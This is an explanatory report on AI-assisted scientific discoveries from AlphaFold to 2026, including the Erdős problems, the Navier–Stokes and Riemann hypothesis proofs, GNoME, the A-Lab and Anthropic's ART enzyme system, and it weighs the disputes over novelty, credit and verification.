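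The same comparison found no effect on drug development. Hill and Stein looked at published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein, an early step towards most drugs, and saw no shift towards the newly predicted proteins by 2024. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many of their tests private. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson did find that clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold 2 as other papers in structural biology. But they found no such gain for the researchers or laboratories using it, and a citation in a clinical article doesn't show that the research led to a treatment.

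Hill and Stein favor the explanation that researchers need more than a structure to start looking for a drug. They first need to know what the protein does and whether it matters in a disease, which takes experiments on cells and animals. Those experiments are now increasing, so the drug research may follow. For now, this is an example of the bottleneck problem. AI made one slow step almost effortless for nearly every known protein, but three years later the next stage of drug development had not measurably changed.

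### The prize and the meaning of "Nobel-level"

In *They cracked the code for proteins' amazing structures* (2024), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced that half of the chemistry prize would go to Baker "for computational protein design". Hassabis and John Jumper, both of Google DeepMind, shared the other half "for protein structure prediction". Baker designs new proteins instead of predicting the shapes of existing ones, and in 2003 he made one unlike any known protein.

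AlphaFold itself could not have won, because Nobel Prizes can go only to people or, for the peace prize, organisations. "An AI wins a Nobel Prize" would be a bad milestone because an AI could do every part of the work and still not win. It would also date the milestone too late. AlphaFold 2's developers won four years after CASP14, which was unusually quick, and many laureates wait decades.

A forecaster could instead define the milestone as AI work important enough for a prize. By that criterion, AI reached it in 2024, or arguably in 2020, when AlphaFold 2 produced the result that the prize later recognised.

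AlphaFold is far from "Nobel-level" if the term also requires autonomy. Biologists chose the problem decades earlier, spent those decades collecting the structures AlphaFold learned from, and set up the competition that defined success. DeepMind's researchers designed the network, building in what they knew about proteins and geometry. AlphaFold only predicts structures, so it falls far short of Amodei's powerful AI and of Kitano's challenge, which requires a system to choose its own topics.

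People also have to decide what to use the predictions for and check them. Hill and Stein give the example of Andrea Pauli, a biochemist who wanted to know how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. Her laboratory had found an essential protein on the egg but didn't know how it recognised sperm. To search for missing partners, her team used a version of AlphaFold that predicts how proteins fit together. AlphaFold proposed the core of the answer by picking out a sperm protein whose role in reproduction was unknown and predicting that it forms a complex with two other sperm proteins. The team's later experiments supported the idea that this complex recognises the protein on the egg.

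One can still argue that the prize shows AI already makes great discoveries. The Academy called structure prediction a discovery. Several earlier Nobel Prizes rewarded people for working out the structure of a single protein, and AlphaFold has predicted the structures of 200 million. The network also learned the rules that connect a sequence to its shape from examples, without anybody programming them in.

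The other view is that the Academy rewarded people for building an instrument. Three years before the prize, Bouatta and colleagues compared structure prediction to a powerful new experimental technique. The 2017 chemistry prize is a close precedent. It went to three scientists for developing cryo-electron microscopy, another way of finding protein structures, and nobody credited the microscope itself with the discovery.

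The view of AlphaFold as an instrument fits this prize better, since the Academy credited the discovery to Hassabis and Jumper. The comparison with earlier laureates is also weaker than it seems, because they had to find a way to see proteins, while AlphaFold learned from the structures that they and their successors collected. But AlphaFold differs from an instrument like a microscope in that nobody can fully explain how it gets from a sequence to a shape, whereas a microscope's designers can explain how it forms an image. If any part of the discovery belongs to the AI, it is this learned relationship between sequence and shape, which scientists have not yet turned into a theory of how proteins fold.

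## Claimed discoveries in mathematics and theoretical physics, 2023 to 2026

AI produced convincing discoveries in mathematics before it did in most other sciences, mainly because mathematicians can check a proof without running experiments. Biologists, for example, have to test AlphaFold's predictions in a laboratory.

The strictest check uses Lean, a programming language for mathematics. An ordinary proof skips steps that an expert reader can fill in, but a Lean proof has to include them all. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, you write the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n*, write their sum as 2(*m* + *n*), and justify the last step by a rule from Lean's library. A small program called the kernel checks the proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow.

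Cook (2026) says in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that writing these proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. AI models can now do most of the writing, and their mistakes matter much less because Lean checks the proofs. If a model gets a proof right once in 1,000 attempts, Lean can reject the other 999 without an expert reading any of them.

People still have to check that the statement in the Lean file is the one they care about. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If somebody typed "odd numbers" instead of "primes", Lean would accept a proof of a trivial fact. Lean also can't show that a proof is new.

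### From FunSearch to the Erdős problems

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, described in *Nature* in December 2023, made progress on the cap set problem. The card game Set is a small version of this problem. Each of its 81 cards has four features with three options each, and players look for three cards that are all alike or all different in every feature. A collection of cards with no such trio can have at most 20 cards. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and the largest known collection without a trio had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512.

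FunSearch did this by having a language model write a short function for ranking the cards. A fixed program used the ranking to build a collection and score it. FunSearch then put the best functions into the model's next prompt, and repeated this on the order of a million times. People chose the problem and wrote everything except the ranking function. The result is easy to confirm, because each pair of cards has exactly one card that completes a trio, so a computer only has to check 130,816 pairs. 512 is a record but may not be the maximum, since FunSearch did not prove that a larger collection is impossible.

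AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, used a similar loop with stronger models and could rewrite whole programs. Its developers tried it on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. In its best-known result, it found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The standard method takes 64, and a method from 1969 takes 49.

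Mathematicians soon pointed out that a method from 1970 needs only 46 multiplications. However, that method assumes that *a* × *b* equals *b* × *a*, which is not always true when the entries are themselves tables. It therefore can't be used repeatedly to multiply larger tables, while AlphaEvolve's method can. AlphaEvolve's result was new, but only if the claim excludes methods that rely on this assumption.

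A more serious mistake about novelty followed in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The Erdős problems are a collection of more than 1,000 questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, some famous and some that hardly anyone has tried to answer. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists them, replied that the post badly misrepresented what had happened. He marked a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution himself, and GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved these ten. Weil deleted the post.

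Finding a forgotten solution can save a mathematician months of work, but it is evidence that AI can search the literature well rather than prove something new. Checking whether a proof is new takes another literature search, and even a thorough one can miss a paper that uses different terms. A model may also reproduce an argument from its training data without citing it, so a proof can look original even to the people who ran the model.

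Google DeepMind had a better claim in 2026, when its system solved nine Erdős problems. The proofs were checked in Lean, so nobody had to trust the company that they were correct. But Lean doesn't check whether a solution is new, so people still had to search for earlier ones to rule out a mistake like Weil's.

A list of solved problems also leaves out the failures, which are included in the results of Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős test from September 2026. Given a fixed budget, AI solved 2 of 68 problems, or about 3%. With so few successes, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%. This result is a much better guide than the announcements to what a mathematician should expect from trying AI on an open problem, though a larger budget might change the result considerably.

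### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

That same month, OpenAI spent several million dollars' worth of computing power on one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids such as water and air. For a fluid of constant density, they are:

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u** · ∇)**u** = −∇*p* + ν∇²**u** + **f**

∇ · **u** = 0

Here **u** is the fluid's velocity, *p* is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (internal friction) and **f** is any external force. The left side of the first equation is the fluid's acceleration, and the right side gives its causes. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed.

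Viscosity tends to smooth out motion. The question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can still reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or "blow-up". In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official description contains four statements, and a proof of any one of them solves the problem:

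- **A:** With no outside force, smooth motion in unlimited space stays smooth forever.
- **B:** The same is true in a space that repeats periodically.
- **C:** In unlimited space, some smooth starting motion and some smooth outside force lead to a breakdown.
- **D:** The same is true in a space that repeats periodically.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof of statements C and D in the official problem description, that solutions can break down when a smooth force acts on the fluid. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, and the force sets up a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand, getting faster without limit. An infinitely strong force could easily cause a breakdown, so the difficulty is keeping the force smooth. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity all become enormous but cancel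 almost exactly, and the smooth force makes up the difference.

The proof solves the problem as the institute wrote it, but it doesn't establish whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force, which many people would consider the real question. Scientific American calls the outside force an often-ignored part of the problem. The result has no immediate practical use, because real fluids are made of molecules and can't move infinitely fast.

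OpenAI used an unreleased model that it had started training on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, so they set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. They gave statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and exchange messages within their group.

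The researchers also tried easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved that problem in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and used OpenAI's Codex tool to pass the most useful ideas between groups. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. They had written about 130 billion tokens and sent each other 2.7 million messages.

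OpenAI's agents seem to have found the proof themselves, but people chose the problem, supplied its variants, decided when to concentrate on it and arranged for ideas to spread. People had also already done much of the mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes a technique that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed over several years. They combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one that blows up. Each solution needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth, so their result did not solve the prize problem. The agents closed that gap. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

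There is strong evidence that the proof is correct. GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and checking it, and OpenAI published the code so that others could repeat the check. Two weeks later, mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that the 166-page proof was technically correct. Official recognition by the Clay institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the institute's prize.

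### Credit and understanding

The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort was about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had spent most of a year extending Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. They wanted to rewrite it in a readable form, but word had reached OpenAI, and they published on 7 September, hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster apologised for one of the three papers, calling it "AI slop".

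He questioned whether OpenAI had learned of his and Alpöge's approach and copied it. The two had kept their drafts in Codex, and he says OpenAI gave him no clear answer when he asked whether its model had trained on them. He also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, wanted to leave Alpöge off any joint paper because Alpöge works for a competitor. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports that Bubeck called the allegations false. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work. It considers it unlikely, but "cannot rule out", that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

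The agents could have found the approach without access to the drafts, since they could read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers, which OpenAI's proof cites. But the rumour itself was valuable, because hearing that somebody has probably solved a famous problem is a good reason to spend millions of dollars on it. A company that hadn't heard it might have given up or tried something else. OpenAI's result is therefore strong evidence that AI can finish a very hard proof, but little evidence about whether AI can tell which problems are ready to be solved.

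On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a letter saying that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians are "severely misaligned" (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, 2026). The companies use famous problems to advertise their models, while mathematicians solve problems mostly to reach a better understanding, which takes time and discussion. The medallists also complained that companies rush to announce solutions without explaining the new ideas or properly crediting earlier work.

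NPR's interviews support the complaint about understanding. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his own research, thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, worries that companies rarely disclose failed approaches, which often lead to later breakthroughs. He also fears that mathematicians will stop sharing unfinished work if a company might use it to finish first.

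These objections matter for forecasts of faster science, though they don't make the proof less of a discovery. Karnofsky's feedback loop depends on each result making the next one easier. A proof that nobody understands settles one question but may contribute little to others, unless AI systems can build on it themselves.

OpenAI responded by setting up an independent group of mathematicians to help it review and share results, although the group has no say over how fast OpenAI pursues them. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by the same unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. According to The Next Web (October 2026), the release included a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem.

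As with other AI-written papers, the number of manuscripts is a poor measure of how much useful work they contain. Lean can check the formal proofs quickly, but people still have to find out which results are important and whether any were already known.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the unforced problem

On 20 November, Alpöge announced a result on an even more famous problem, the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, is about where the zeta function equals zero. If it is true, the number of primes below any given number stays as close as possible to the formula that predicts it. Alpöge posted a four-page note and a 17-million-line Lean proof, which he had produced in about six weeks with an internal version of Claude.

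He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in those parts and that his own summary of them might make no sense, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026).

Outsiders checked this proof unusually thoroughly. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematics library, certified it within a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they confirmed that the Lean statement was the Riemann hypothesis, then ran several independently written proof checkers in case one had a bug. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated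 the checks and found no errors. Alpöge also claims a more general version of the hypothesis, but the two organisations certified only the original.

The Clay institute has not decided whether to award him the prize. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster published a 79-page paper on Navier–Stokes, claiming that a fluid can blow up without an outside force. This would be a stronger result than OpenAI's because it would refute statement A and also prove statement C, since zero force counts as a smooth force. The table lists the similar announcements separately because they are easy to confuse.

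| Claim | Who announced it | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| The Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force | Buckmaster and Alpöge, 7 September | They checked it in Lean |
| The Navier–Stokes equations can blow up under a smooth force | OpenAI, 8 September | OpenAI checked it in Lean and published the code; mathematicians think it is correct |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | Alpöge, 20 November | Two Lean organisations certified the statement and the proof |
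| The Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force | Alpöge and Buckmaster, 20 November | As of 25 November, no outsider had reported checking it, and they had not released a numerical certificate that the proof needs |

The best results have improved very quickly. In 2023, AI could set a record on a problem where a program scored every answer. In October 2025, the most prominent claim that AI had solved open problems rested on a mistake about the literature. Thirteen months later, specialists certified an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Academic mathematicians told NPR in September 2026 that most of the change they had noticed came in the previous six months.

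It is harder to tell how quickly AI has improved on typical problems, because companies choose which successes to announce and now use far more computing power on a single attempt. AI solved only 2 of the 68 open problems in Epoch's September test, which suggests that most were still out of reach on an ordinary budget, although the test came before the Riemann proof. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, said that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved. AI will probably solve more famous problems soon, but it is much less certain that it can solve whichever problem a mathematician happens to need.

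### Theoretical physics

AI has also done well at work in theoretical physics that is close to mathematics. In February 2026, four physicists and Weil published a result about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Andrew Strominger of Harvard had chosen a problem that he could state clearly but had failed to solve. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes how GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer and an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. The group then spent a week checking the calculations by hand. They could check the result because it follows mathematically from a theory that physicists already accept. Alex Lupsasca, one of the physicists, called it the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI, though he also works for OpenAI.

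Nathaniel Craig, a particle physicist visiting OpenAI, used GPT-6 Astra in a similar way in October. Physicists often replace continuous space with a grid so they can define and calculate the effects of forces precisely. This works well for the strong force but badly for the weak force, which treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. Craig proposed extending Martin Lüscher's 1998 solution for a simpler case, and Astra wrote most of the proof over several rounds of revision. In *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, wrote that he had not followed the details of the 123-page preprint, but found it interesting that Craig had apparently never published on this kind of theory before and was using AI to supply some of the missing expertise.

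Venkatesa Chandrasekaran's preprint of 25 November is much more ambitious. Physicists describe gravity with general relativity, and matter and the other forces with quantum mechanics. When they combine the two theories in the usual way, some calculations give infinite answers. Chandrasekaran, who works at OpenAI and is affiliated with Stanford, proposes a quantum theory of gravity that avoids this. He spent months on it with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens and computing power from OpenAI.

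His theory describes a causal diamond, the region between the light spreading out from one event and the light converging on a later one. He first solves some of Einstein's equations on the edge of this region in the ordinary way, and only then converts the result into quantum form. He reports that:

- a calculation in which two gravitons (the quantum particles of gravity) appear and disappear gives a finite answer
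- a limited region has a finite number of possible states
- the theory reproduces the standard formula for a black hole's entropy, which is proportional to the area of its horizon
- it leads back to Einstein's equations at low energies

Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* lists several gaps acknowledged in the preprint: the theory covers only empty space, one important step is plausible but unproven, and there is nothing yet that an experiment could measure. A critic in *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) adds that Chandrasekaran assumes a basic symmetry of general relativity as an axiom without showing that a consistent theory with that symmetry exists, and that showing this is a large part of the difficulty of quantum gravity.

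Other physicists disagreed about how much he had achieved. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports that Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London thought the preprint solved none of the serious problems. Oppenheim favours a rival theory, but he gave specific reasons, and he had Claude review the preprint, a check that found more than a dozen problems. Woit called it worthless and a publicity stunt. Nirmalya Kajuri was impressed by the amount of work in it, which he thought would have taken years before AI.

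Kajuri's point about speed could be right even if the theory is wrong. But producing theories faster helps much less when nobody can quickly tell which are correct. Lean could at most confirm that Chandrasekaran's conclusions follow from his assumptions, not that the assumptions describe the universe. Chandrasekaran has said that physicists need human judgement to tell whether a result is legitimate or relevant. According to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), he leaves the choice of question and physical assumptions to the scientist.

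This matters for forecasting because Sam Altman has suggested quantum gravity as a test of AGI. In September 2025 he asked the physicist David Deutsch whether a model that solved it and could explain its reasoning would count as AGI, and Deutsch thought it would. The preprint doesn't meet that standard, since a person directed the work and few physicists would call the problem solved. But a future attempt could be harder to judge, because a theory might be consistent and still wrong.

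The preprint's main successes so far are in reproducing formulas that physicists already had. A theory that failed to reproduce them would be in doubt, but an author who knows the answers can keep adjusting a theory until it gives them. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), published five days before the preprint, uses general relativity to explain the difference between matching known results and predicting new ones. Einstein's theory accounted for a known oddity in Mercury's orbit without being adjusted to fit it, but physicists still wanted a prediction. The theory also predicted how far starlight bends near the Sun, and astronomers tested this during an eclipse in 1919. Chandrasekaran has not yet offered a prediction that anyone could test in this way.

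## Claimed discoveries in biology and materials science, 2023 to 2026

No experiment can yet test Chandrasekaran's theory of gravity. Experiments are usually possible in biology and materials science, but they are slow and often ambiguous, and companies tend to announce results before all of them are done. A claimed discovery may therefore be only a prediction, a confirmed observation, or an understood mechanism. In the kidney project, the guess that one protein drives scarring is a prediction. If mice without the protein scar less, the team has a confirmed observation. It understands the mechanism once it can explain how the protein causes scarring. All three are useful, but a prediction can easily sound like a mechanism in a press release.

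### GNoME and the A-Lab

In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind described GNoME, a neural network that predicts which crystals are stable. Roughly, a crystal is stable if its atoms couldn't release energy by rearranging into other compounds. A program proposed new crystals, often by swapping elements in known ones, and GNoME discarded those it predicted to be unstable. A slower physics calculation checked the rest, and its results became training data for the next round.

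GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystals that looked stable compared with known materials. About 380,000 still looked stable when the new crystals were also compared with each other. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of these. That is good evidence that GNoME can predict real crystals, but it covers only 0.2% of the 380,000 and doesn't show how many of the others a chemist could make.

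The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. More than 18,000 contained radioactive elements such as promethium and protactinium, which are far too scarce for practical use. They also objected to calling the predictions "materials", because nobody had shown that the compounds had any function. Google DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed to the hundreds of predicted crystals that other scientists had made. Those crystals support the claim about stability but don't show that the predicted compounds are useful, so the 2.2 million figure is best read as a count of candidates.

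The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, tried to make predicted compounds. Its software proposed recipes based on published ones, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured how the products scattered X-rays. Other software identified the compounds from the X-ray pattern, and when an attempt failed, the lab tried a new recipe. In November 2023, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

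A group that included the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave reanalysed the data and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They believed that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with disordered atoms. For example, the software might predict a crystal in which iron and manganese atoms occupy separate, fixed positions. In a real sample, the two metals may share the same positions at random, and chemists may have made that disordered version decades ago. An ordered crystal usually adds faint extra lines to the X-ray pattern, so the A-Lab needed to find those lines before claiming a new compound. The group also objected to the remaining third for other reasons, including poor matches between the X-ray data and the claimed structures.

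Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better than the software had, and said the purpose had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a reasonable defence of the robotic work, since the robots did make and test dozens of samples with little help. But the paper also claimed new compounds, and the critics' case against that claim is strong. The weak step was identifying the samples, which is a serious problem because an autonomous laboratory uses the same analysis to decide what to try next.

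### Google's AI co-scientist

Google's AI co-scientist works on hypotheses and leaves the experiments to people. Juraj Gottweis and colleagues introduced it in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025). A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, and several agents, all built on Google's Gemini model, then work on it:

1. A generation agent reads papers and proposes hypotheses.
2. A reflection agent criticises them, checking whether they are plausible and whether someone has published them before.
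3. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, often through a simulated debate, and gives each one a rating like a chess player's.
4. An evolution agent combines and improves the best ones, which then re-enter the tournament.
5. A meta-review agent looks for criticisms that keep recurring and passes them on to the other agents.

The ratings depend on how a language model evaluates each hypothesis, so an experiment might not support a highly rated one. Google therefore needed tests that could show whether a hypothesis was correct.

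José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London ran the best-known test of the co-scientist. They study pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria by exploiting phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Identical pieces turn up in very different species, which is puzzling because a phage can usually infect only a few kinds of bacteria. After years of work, the Imperial group had found that the DNA packs itself into its own shell and then attaches tails from different phages. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, so using several types lets the DNA reach several species. The group had not yet published this finding when they gave the co-scientist the question. After two days, it ranked the correct hypothesis first.

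This was a better test than most because the system couldn't have looked up the full answer, though it could look up much of it. *New Scientist* reported that the group had published a paper in 2023 showing that these pieces of DNA take phage tails, and had given it to the co-scientist. The missing step was that the tails could come from phages that infect other species. Penadés said the system had put together pieces that had all been published separately.

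That is still useful, since the group had not seen the answer until its experiments pointed to it. However, Penadés and Costa had also chosen a question they knew had an answer, and they knew which background was relevant. A scientist with an open problem can't be sure of either. The co-scientist predicted a mechanism, and the Imperial group's experiments provided the evidence that the prediction was correct.

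Later systems connected hypotheses and experiments more closely. *Nature* published work on FutureHouse's Robin and a second AI system in May 2026. In an accompanying article quoted by Clinical Laboratory International, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine saw a shift towards "a laboratory discovery cycle with AI involved in every step". Robin still relied on people to do the bench work.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

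The most disputed biological claim came from Anthropic, which set up a biology laboratory in the spring of 2026 and announced the laboratory's first result on 23 September in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). Anthropic claimed that Claude had made the discovery autonomously, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could read DNA sequences to help find more reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists already used some of these enzymes as laboratory tools, and had sorted many of the bacterial ones into groups, most of which seemed to work with a neighbouring gene. Biologists usually look for more by writing programs that search for particular features, but Yoon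 and colleagues point out that these programs miss unusual features their programmers didn't think to include. A biologist reading the DNA might notice such features, but nobody can read billions of sequences.

Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, and SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* describe how the search went:

1. The scientists asked Claude to find interesting, undescribed reverse transcriptases in a database of 1.94 billion clusters of similar proteins. They suggested unknown partner genes beside the enzyme as a clue, but did not mention repeated DNA.
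2. About 950 agents running Claude Mythos 5 worked for 21 hours and used about 210 million tokens. They examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases and narrowed them down to about 3,500 candidates.
3. A supervising agent sent another agent to look at the DNA just before an unusual group of these genes. The second agent loaded it as plain text and noticed a short sequence that kept recurring at regular intervals.
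4. That agent counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, searched the literature for anything similar and wrote a report for the scientists.
5. The system was among the 20 candidates that the agents selected for detailed analysis.

Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs mainly in unusually large phages and consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene whose protein has no known function, and an array of 3 to 21 repeats.

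A 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described the enzyme in a phage called MarsHill, along with a neighbouring stretch of noncoding DNA, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*. Anthropic acknowledged the earlier work on the enzyme. It claims that Claude appears to be the first to recognise the array and the partner protein as parts of a larger system, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*.

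Human scientists then did the laboratory work and found that the array produces a set of separate short RNAs. Measurements that other researchers had published on a phage called SA1 showed that, fifteen minutes after infection, these RNAs make up as much as 8% of all the RNA copied from the phage's DNA. The array probably has a function, because a phage would be unlikely to make so much RNA that had no use.

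| Question about ART | What the evidence showed at the announcement |
|---|---|
| Does a repeat array sit beside the enzyme's gene? | Yes, in the DNA of a number of phages |
| Does the array produce RNA? | Yes, a set of separate short RNAs |
| Does the enzyme work? | Not shown |
| Does the enzyme use those RNAs? | Not shown |
| What does ART do for the phage? | Unknown |
| Can it edit genes? | Not shown |
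| Have independent experts reviewed the paper? | No, it was a preprint |

In CRISPR, short RNAs from a similar array guide an enzyme to matching DNA, which lets scientists program the system. ART's RNAs might have a comparable role, but ART lacks the genes for CRISPR's Cas proteins, and the gaps between its repeats are 120 to 220 DNA letters long, compared with around 30 in CRISPR. Anthropic defends the comparison by arguing that the few known systems with this combination of features are all programmable and can cut, copy or insert DNA. This argument by analogy makes ART worth testing but doesn't establish what ART does.

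Feng Zhang's laboratory at MIT also searched genetic databases and found a family of systems, mostly in phages, with regularly spaced repeats, which it named TIGR-Tas. The family stood out after the team used a language model trained on proteins to group the results. According to MIT's McGovern Institute, the repeats encode RNA guides that interact with the accompanying proteins. Nobody has yet shown this kind of connection for ART, though further work could.

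Amodei's public statements went further than the evidence, though he qualified them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that he told the UN Security Council that the finding was "preliminary" but might be a new gene-editing mechanism with uses in gene therapy. He made a similar suggestion on X, and shares in gene-editing companies fell soon after the announcement. Investors had very little evidence to act on, since Anthropic had not shown that the enzyme was active or that it could edit anything.

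### What other biologists thought

Zhang read the report before publication and called the repeats "genuinely intriguing", in comments that Anthropic released. A CNN report carried by Scripps News includes comments from several biologists who had no part in the work. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota found the results very interesting, but noted that the results don't demonstrate gene editing or explain what is happening. The agents used their own judgement about what was interesting, which Gustavo Sudre of King's College London called "a real shift" from asking an AI to analyse a dataset. He also said that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

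*Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes a widely shared critical post by the biologist Lucas Harrington. He argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

CRISPR's history supports Harrington, since it took 25 years to get from noticing the repeats to a gene-cutting tool. Modern methods should be much faster, but ART has only just begun the same process and may have no practical use. Even so, calling the search itself "easy" seems unfair. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for such an analysis, and researchers who looked at this enzyme and the DNA beside it in 2021 apparently didn't report the repeats.

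It is harder to judge how much of the search the AI did alone. The repeats were not in the instructions, and Yoon and colleagues found signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that the agent noticed the pattern by looking at the sequence. But biologists chose the type of enzyme, the database and the clue about partner genes. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that Yoon used to work in Jennifer Doudna's laboratory. A less experienced group might have had the same 950 agents search somewhere much less promising.

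### The priority dispute

Within days of the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had already found the same system, telling CNN it was "essentially the same finding". The research was unpublished, but he had used Claude extensively for it and had shared drafts of his dissertation, analyses and descriptions of these systems through his private account. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude.

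Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work and says he can't prove that it did. He sees one possible explanation in information about his research reaching the model through training. He finds it more plausible that the search involved more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies.

Anthropic denies learning from Mestre's conversations. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that the company says it did not train the model on users' transcripts, and notes no established evidence that it used his work. Mestre has nevertheless stopped using Claude.

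Independent discovery is a plausible explanation. Scientists who search the same public databases for the same type of enzyme will sometimes find the same thing, and Amodei said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. The agents' records also show a route to ART that didn't require Mestre's drafts. But they can't rule out an influence, because training on his material could have made the model more likely to pick out this pattern, and the records wouldn't show that. Anthropic could let an outside auditor search its training data for Mestre's material. It could also repeat the enzyme search with a model trained before he shared anything, although an older model might fail because it was less capable.

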